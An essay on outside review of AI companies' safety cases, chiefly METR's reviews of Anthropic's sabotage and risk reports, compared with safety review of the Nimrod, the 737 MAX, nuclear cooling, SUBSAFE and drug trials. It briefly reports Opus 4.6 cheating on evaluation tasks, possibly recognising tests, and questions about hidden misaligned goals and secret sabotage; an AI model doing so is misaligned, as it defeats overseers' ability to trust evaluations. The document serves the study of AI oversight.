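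METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the reviewers sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

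Of all the reviews, this is the clearest case of outsiders uncovering a factual mistake that mattered to a safety argument. An internal Anthropic team was reviewing the same report at about the same time, but the mistake came to light because of METR's question. The reviewers simply asked the company to check something its staff had assumed, and they could do so only because they knew enough about the training.

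An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought Opus 4 might be able to reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down.

Anthropic also revised its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in response to a first draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, and the reviewers then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Their main remaining worry was that the model could tell when it was being tested. They also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. They had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on their tasks, against 5 for its predecessor, though the two set-ups weren't identical. They agreed that the overall risk was very low, but were uncertain about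 Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

Anthropic's private answers sometimes resolved an objection. The reviewers had complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why Opus 4.6 refused less often to help with safety research, and they withdrew the complaint once they heard the reason. Anthropic also told them that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at secret sabotage than the published score suggested. This made them slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

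### The survey of 16 employees

The May review gives the clearest example of a weak argument for a conclusion that is probably true. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and therefore could not fully automate AI research. It then treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research of any kind was very low. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

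The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven employees said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic messaged the last five directly to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the problems with this survey. The most serious is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, the results would have looked even more reassuring than they did, even though 45% is not a very low chance. The reviewers suggested adding an option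 for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Following up only the worrying answers can also bias the count. Suppose, hypothetically, that 4 of the 16 employees really believe the threshold is close, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the four gives a reassuring answer by mistake, and 3 of the other 12 give worrying ones, for a total of 6 worrying answers. Following up those six corrects the three false alarms but misses the mistaken reassuring answer, so the company counts three believers instead of four. METR treated the follow-up as a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

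One of the five employees never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in its "none". Anthropic could accurately have reported that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. One missing answer hardly changes the estimated risk, but the published summary was stronger than the data supported. The reviewers learned this from Anthropic and expected the company to correct the report.

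The reviewers had smaller complaints about the survey's wording. Employees read in its introduction that their answers would be a main input into deciding whether a stricter level of safeguards was needed. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The reviewers also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps with their work, because METR's trials with software developers had made it sceptical of such estimates.

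Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, which ruled out only full automation. An AI that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up research enormously even if people still chose what to study, and that would be dangerous for much the same reasons as full automation. The criticism looks even stronger in hindsight, because six months later METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with human researchers still in charge.

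The reviewers wrote that, from the evidence in the original report alone, they would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. They agreed with the conclusion because of METR's own tests and the public's months of using Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. In terms of the formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, they found the argument flawed and then used other evidence to estimate the risk. A company that looked only at the final verdict might think the reviewers had accepted its reasoning.

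### Just under a factor of two

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

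The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, and a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was confident the figure was below 2, which the private version shows it wasn't. The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

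The October review covered a different part of the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to work from, so they could examine the reasoning but could do little to check the facts behind it.

The November assessment went much further, because METR collected its own evidence on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. That is a little over six person-months, about 50% more than the review of DeepMind's case. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power,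 staff numbers and the use of AI. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering the rest of the evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, and said that it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

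When the team included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. The team said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

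Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The redactions matter more because of this ambiguity. Readers would lose little by trusting METR to report a simple measurement correctly, but other scientists might well interpret ambiguous evidence differently if they could see it.

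### What needed private access

Reviewers could find most of the flaws in reasoning from published text alone. The DeepMind reviewers needed only that text to spot the undefined terms, the overlapping tests and the weak comparison with employees. A careful reader of Anthropic's February report could have noticed that AI might speed up research without fully automating it. Comparing Anthropic's two sabotage reports was enough to see that the 2026 report left out an assumption the company had relied on in 2025, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. Such use would give the model more chances to do harm under weaker safeguards. METR pointed out that the 2026 report should have included this assumption.

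Uninvited critics found similar weaknesses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of one of his objections without changing its conclusion. He also finds it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understands its argument that they aren't catastrophic enough by themselves.

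The errors that reviewers could find only with private access were mostly errors of fact. They included errors about the training pressure that Anthropic had called negligible, the employee who never answered the question, and the estimate of 1.97 behind "not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic had no strong reason to keep some of the facts private. The survey questions, for example, contain nothing that would obviously help an attacker or a competitor. If Anthropic had published them, anyone who designs questionnaires could have seen the problem with "<50%" in a few minutes. The training pressure and the growth estimates are harder to publish because they reveal more about how the company builds its models. A company that published its methods in full and kept only sensitive results private would therefore benefit much more from public scrutiny.

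Outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything. When Anthropic looked for incidents in its cybersecurity tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found a fourth in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident without the outside reviewers, but a count of the errors they found would not include it.

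### Why the verdicts haven't changed

No review so far has overturned a developer's conclusion that the risk was low. The DeepMind reviewers came closest when they found the case inadequate for a high-stakes decision, but they didn't argue that Gemini was dangerous. The simplest explanation is that these models posed little catastrophic risk. But reviewers may have been unable to get evidence that would have shown otherwise, or may have hesitated to contradict a company whose cooperation they needed. The reviews alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

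The evidence does not show how much outsiders add to internal review, because there is no comparison group. The closest is the internal team that reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, but it had a different role and different information from the outside reviewers. A fairer test would be to plant known errors in a safety case, give copies to company staff, outsiders with private access and readers of the public version, and count the errors each group found in the same number of hours.

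In March, METR also said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The strength of this evidence depends on the danger. It is weak evidence against secret dangerous goals, because a scheming model would mostly behave well while it waited for an opportunity. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has such goals, and a 10% chance that such a model would give itself away in its first few weeks, a few quiet weeks lower the first estimate only to about 4.5%.

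People are more likely to notice a model's abilities than its hidden goals. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model can automate a field of research, and a 90% chance that somebody would notice within months if it could. Several months without any such report lower the 5% estimate to about 0.5%. Public use without such reports therefore supports the May verdict, which was about ability, much more strongly than the March verdict, which was partly about hidden goals.

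Whether a record shows incidents also depends on how hard anyone has looked. When METR wrote in March, no one had yet noticed the January incident in Anthropic's transcripts. It happened in a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR said, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months. Even strong evidence from public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't exist until people are using the model.

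## How closed safety review failed in aircraft and nuclear power, and where it worked

Outside reviewers have corrected some of AI companies' safety arguments, but no disaster has yet shown whether a review missed a fatal flaw. Aviation and nuclear power have longer records of safety review. After an RAF Nimrod and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, official investigators read the private files and worked out who had checked what. In the United States, a public hearing on reactor cooling revealed private doubts in 1972 without an accident to prompt it.

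### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed section of very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

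The dangerous layout was decades old. The armed forces began requiring safety cases in 2002, which gave engineers a reason to re-examine the design for such problems. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team commissioned that work and finished the case, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE's engineers had to list the Nimrod's hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one was, and show that it was under control. They left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified.

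At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ supported signing off the work without having read BAE's reports. The project team then took on the remaining hazards itself and handled them badly.

Anyone who counted the open hazards in the reports would have known that the work was unfinished, even without understanding fuel systems. But the Nimrod had flown for over 30 years, and most of the people involved assumed that it was safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry accepted BAE's work with little review or challenge.

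BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Even if BAE is right, the safety case was incomplete, because H73 was already open and unclassified before XV230 crashed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

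The FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check designs on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined this arrangement in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that did these checks, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's airliners. At first the FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. By 2016 the share was 87%, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA originally kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

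The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of what the FAA didn't know. Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is harsher than that of the other inquiries, but it broadly agrees with them on the facts about MCAS. In the table, "delegate" means a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA.

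| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. | At least four delegates learned of the result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. | A delegate agreed to the plan. The committee has no evidence that the FAA heard about it. |
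| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed them. | The delegate did not tell the FAA. |

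The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but the engineers certifying the aircraft did not, and Boeing never sent them documents describing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Some of this was within the rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to pass on the simulator result.

Boeing also didn't update its formal safety analysis when the design changed. The analysis covered version C of the software requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Version D added low speeds, and the aircraft entered service with version E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version after C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need for an update.

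One of the calculations was questionable too. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range, so the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still pass. The international team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for safety calculations like this one. This adjustment also makes little sense for a faulty sensor, which can set off MCAS in ordinary flight, as happened in both crashes.

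Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The FAA first did its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. It concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). FAA managers were still reviewing the analysis when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

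Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review team thinks it need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But the team believes the FAA would probably have secured design changes that improved safety if it had been involved in certifying MCAS.

### The hearings on emergency core cooling

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the US government's test station in Idaho simulated such a break on a small model with electric heaters in place of fuel. Steam carried the emergency water out through the break, and almost none of it reached the heaters.

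The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Manufacturers had given it computer calculations showing that emergency cooling would work in a full-sized reactor, and it set up an internal task force to review them. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that allowed licensing to continue as long as the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing stayed below 2,300°F (1,260°C). Two AEC specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised that the calculations weren't reliable enough to base licensing on. The task force didn't take their advice, and the public didn't hear about it.

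The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group in Massachusetts, published a critique of the interim rules. Opponents of individual plants began raising the issue in licensing hearings around the country, so the AEC called one national hearing to settle it. The hearing ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript.

Opponents could demand documents and cross-examine the AEC's witnesses, and they did so for weeks. The advice from Rosen and Colmar became public, as did the doubts of researchers at Oak Ridge and Idaho whom the AEC was paying to study the problem. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. The outside scientists had found real weaknesses on their own, but much of the most damaging evidence came from people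 who worked for the AEC or its laboratories and now had to answer questions in public.

In December 1973 the AEC adopted a stricter rule that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C), limited how much of the casing could oxidise, and made companies use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate. Some plants had to reduce power temporarily. The AEC also moved its safety research out of the division that reactor builders had influenced most. In 1974 Congress split the agency in two, partly because of its conflicting roles.

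The critics had wanted an even stricter rule. Larger tests in Idaho from the late 1970s suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the 1973 assumptions implied, and in 1988 the new regulator allowed more realistic calculations. The rule therefore probably cost more than necessary. But nobody had those test results in 1973, and the doubters were right that the calculations were largely unproven.

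Even in this hearing, both sides concentrated on the sudden break of a big pipe. Eighteen months of hostile questioning improved the analysis of that accident, but didn't lead people to ask the more important question of what would happen if operators misread a small leak. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a small valve stuck open, operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted.

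### How closed review breaks down

The same faults recur in these cases, and most of them have little to do with technical skill.

| What goes wrong | An example |
|---|---|
| The review exists to confirm a conclusion. | People treated the Nimrod safety case as paperwork for an aircraft they already believed was safe. |
| The company under review picks or pays the reviewer. | Boeing employed the delegates who checked its designs for the FAA. |
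| The company withholds facts. | BAE did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. |
| Someone narrows the scope. | Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, so the FAA paid it little attention. |
| Dissent doesn't reach the people who decide. | A Boeing delegate told colleagues about the danger of faulty sensor data, but not the FAA. |
| Review stops at approval. | Five months after the MAX was certified, Boeing reported that a sensor warning didn't work on most of the aircraft. A delegate agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. |

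These faults reinforced each other. The FAA had little reason to ask for simulator results on a system that Boeing had described as a minor addition. The delegates could have told the FAA about them, but 39% of those who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting that pressure. Boeing's procedures also required delegates to try to resolve a problem internally before taking it to the FAA.

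A regulator can suppress dissent as well. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes FAA managers overruling their own experts on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason people don't report them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even while organisations followed formal procedures.

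AI companies' redactions may similarly hide important facts, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals may discourage staff from speaking up, though nobody has shown that either led to an unsafe decision.

### Why the failures can mislead

Inquiries like these start with a disaster, and no committee writes a report when a certification engineer quietly makes a manufacturer fix a dangerous design. The system that approved the 737 MAX had a very good record overall. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, pointed out that US airlines had suffered one passenger death in more than ten years, and that airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

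Suppose that 10 out of 100 closed reviews end in disaster, and inquiries find that companies withheld important facts in 9 of the 10. If companies also withheld facts in 81 of the 90 reviews that ended well, withholding would have made no difference, because disaster would have followed 10% of the reviews with withheld facts (9 of 90) and 10% of the reviews without (1 of 10).

If companies had withheld facts in only 9 of the 90 successful reviews, disaster would have followed 50% of the reviews with withheld facts and about 1% of the others. The inquiries would look the same in both examples, because investigators examine only the 10 disasters.

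Investigators can partly overcome this problem by tracing how a missing fact affected a decision. The FAA probably would not have removed MCAS from the pilots' manual so easily if it had known about the redesign and the 10-second test. This case supports the claim that withholding facts is dangerous, but we can't infer from it how often closed review fails.

Using the cooling hearings as evidence introduces the opposite bias. People remember them because they uncovered something. Public hearings that took months and found nothing don't become case studies, so we can learn little from one success about how often open hearings are worth the trouble.

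### A closed system with a strong record

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, keeps its detailed records secret. The Navy created it after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room, that the spray had led to a reactor shutdown, and that the crew had then been unable to empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of them substandard. The submarine went back to sea with many other joints untested.

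SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the parts that let it recover from flooding. It divides authority among three groups:

- A programme manager is responsible for the cost and the schedule.
- An independent technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow any exceptions. A manager who is running late can choose only among options that these engineers accept.
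- A separate safety and quality office checks that the work meets the standards.

Builders must keep written evidence, such as measurements and test results, that critical work meets the standards. An experienced engineer's assurance that a part is fine can't replace missing evidence. Auditors check each submarine before the Navy certifies it, and also audit the shipyards and the programme's headquarters. Many of them come from other parts of the programme, so they know the work but don't answer to the manager whose submarine they are inspecting. After certification, anyone who opens a critical system has to document the work and show that the system still meets the standards.

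The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. The *Scorpion* had not received its full SUBSAFE work or certification, but nobody has established why it sank, so certification might not have saved it.

Comparing 16 losses with one makes the programme look better than the evidence justifies, because submarines in the 1920s were far more primitive. Of the three submarines the Navy lost between 1946 and 1963, only *Thresher* clearly sank from the kind of failure SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. One of the others was lost after a battery explosion and fire, and the other after a collision. At a rate of one loss like *Thresher*'s every 18 years, there would have been about 3.5 such losses on average in the 63 years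 since, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3% (e<sup>−3.5</sup>). But a rate estimated from one sinking is unreliable. If the true rate without SUBSAFE was one loss in 60 years, the chance of seeing none would be about 35%. The record is good evidence that the programme helps, though not proof.

SUBSAFE's closed oversight also missed a long-running fraud. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified test results for steel castings meant for Navy submarines. The fraud came to light when a colleague at the foundry noticed altered records. No submarine is known to have failed because of the steel, but the perfect record of certified submarines may be partly luck.

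### Independence or openness

SUBSAFE's reviewers work for the Navy or its contractors, and the public can't read their reports. But they have technical standards to apply, access to the evidence, and bosses who aren't responsible for delivering the submarine on time. They can also block a submarine's certification. This combination seems to matter more than whether the reviewers are external or the documents are public.

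Formal independence isn't enough. QinetiQ was the Nimrod's independent adviser, but it didn't read the reports. SUBSAFE's rules would have required BAE to produce evidence that it had dealt with each hazard, and an auditor to check for that evidence.

Publishing the MAX's safety assessment might not have prevented the crashes either. If the FAA was right that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from the assessment, thousands of readers might have missed the danger too. More limited openness could have helped a great deal. If Boeing had left MCAS in the manual, pilots would have known it existed, and some might have asked what it would do if a sensor failed.

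The AEC had good experts and good evidence, but no independent group with the authority to stop licensing. The hearing partly made up for this by forcing the AEC to defend its decision to people it couldn't overrule in private. Publishing the interim rules let the Union of Concerned Scientists criticise them immediately, but it took cross-examination and access to documents to reveal how many of the AEC's own people agreed with the criticism.

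AI companies are closer to the AEC's position than the Navy's, because their outside evaluators can't stop a release. The field also lacks settled standards like those for a submarine's pipes, so even a reviewer with full authority would often have to rely on judgment. The case for letting outsiders see the arguments and question the people who made them is stronger until an independent reviewer has both the standards and the power to block a release.

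Outsiders can also check whether a reviewer is independent. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog that publishes its audits, did this for the FAA after the MAX crashes. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (Department of Transportation OIG, 2021) found that Boeing's system did not ensure that delegates were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations. The online record lists two as still open, including one to change the rule for certifying new versions of old aircraft. That rule had made it easier to overlook MCAS. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (Department of Transportation OIG, October 2024) concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing problems in Boeing's factories were not effective. The FAA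 was still struggling to oversee Boeing three years after the OIG published its first findings.

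## What open scrutiny did in medicines, cryptography and banking

Medicines, cryptography and banking allow better comparisons of openness and secrecy than crash inquiries and famous public hearings, from which we can't tell how often openness helps. Researchers have compared published versions of drug trials with the versions in regulators' files. Cryptographers have attacked both open and secret ciphers, and bank supervisors have published the kind of test results they used to keep confidential.

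### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its main trials, but it has had much more freedom over which ones to publish in medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials with what appeared in print. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

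The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that the team thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's assessment. A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

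The journals also exaggerated the drugs' benefit, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. On average, the drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. In practice, the exaggeration was smaller than it sounds. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo about 61% of the time by the journals' figure and 59% by the FDA's.

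Unlike the FAA with the 737 MAX, the FDA had the full evidence, and it approved all 12 drugs. The selective publishing misled doctors, patients and other researchers, who had to rely on what companies and journals chose to print. The study is good evidence against relying on a developer's own publications, but it doesn't show that public scrutiny would have changed the FDA's decisions. Turner's team could do the study only because the FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

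Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved. In the period between the two groups of drugs, medical journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and Congress had made registration and the reporting of results compulsory. The researchers think these rules played a major part, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity against antidepressant makers might have brought much of the improvement anyway. Four drugs are also a small sample, and five of the six unpublished trials were of the same drug.

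Publishing a trial doesn't guarantee that readers learn its result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 depression trials, most of them the same ones. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. In 10 of the 25, the article dropped unfavourable outcomes or made a more favourable one the main result. Another 5 had an abstract that said the treatment worked. The remaining 10 articles had neither problem.

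### Heart trials before and after the registry

A heart trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they have a good chance of finding one that improved by luck. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that opened in 2000, makes this harder because researchers have to declare their main outcome in public, and anyone can compare it with the published article.

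*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

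Chance would very rarely produce such a large drop. But in this sample all the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Kaplan and Irvin could reject some rival explanations. For example, researchers compared drugs with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later drugs didn't face tougher competition in that sense. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Either change could still explain the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused it.

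The later trials provide their best evidence that it did. In 12 of the 25, patients did significantly better on some heart-related measure that wasn't the declared outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, they could have reported nearly half of these trials as successes.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials in their list had received their first funding before the registry opened, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. Registration can't have shaped how those trials began, but it could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, when the temptation is probably greatest.

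### The fight over Tamiflu

The United States had bought nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, before swine flu arrived in 2009. Health officials said the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives. Most of these claims came from a single 2003 analysis of ten Roche trials. The FDA knew about the same ten trials, concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and made Roche say so on the label.

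In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. He pointed out that its review of flu drugs relied on the 2003 analysis, and that eight of the ten trials in that analysis had never been published in full in a journal. The reviewers then asked Roche for the data.

*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) gives the reviewers' account of what followed. Roche first offered them the data under a contract that would have barred them from disclosing the data or even the contract's existence, and they refused to sign. In December 2009 the company publicly promised the full reports within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total. Over the next year and a half, it justified withholding the rest by saying that the reviewers already had everything they needed, that some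 of them lacked independence, and that judging medicines was a job for regulators. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not have full reports for at least 15 of the trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

The EMA had recently begun releasing trial reports on request, and in 2011 it gave the reviewers more than 25,000 pages. Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug, eventually handed over more. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on 107 reports. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but made about one adult in 28 nauseous and one in 22 vomit. It found no significant effect on hospital admissions, but the margin of error was nearly one percentage point in either direction, so the trials couldn't rule out a useful reduction.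 There was too little evidence for the claims that governments had relied on, but the trials didn't show that those claims were false.

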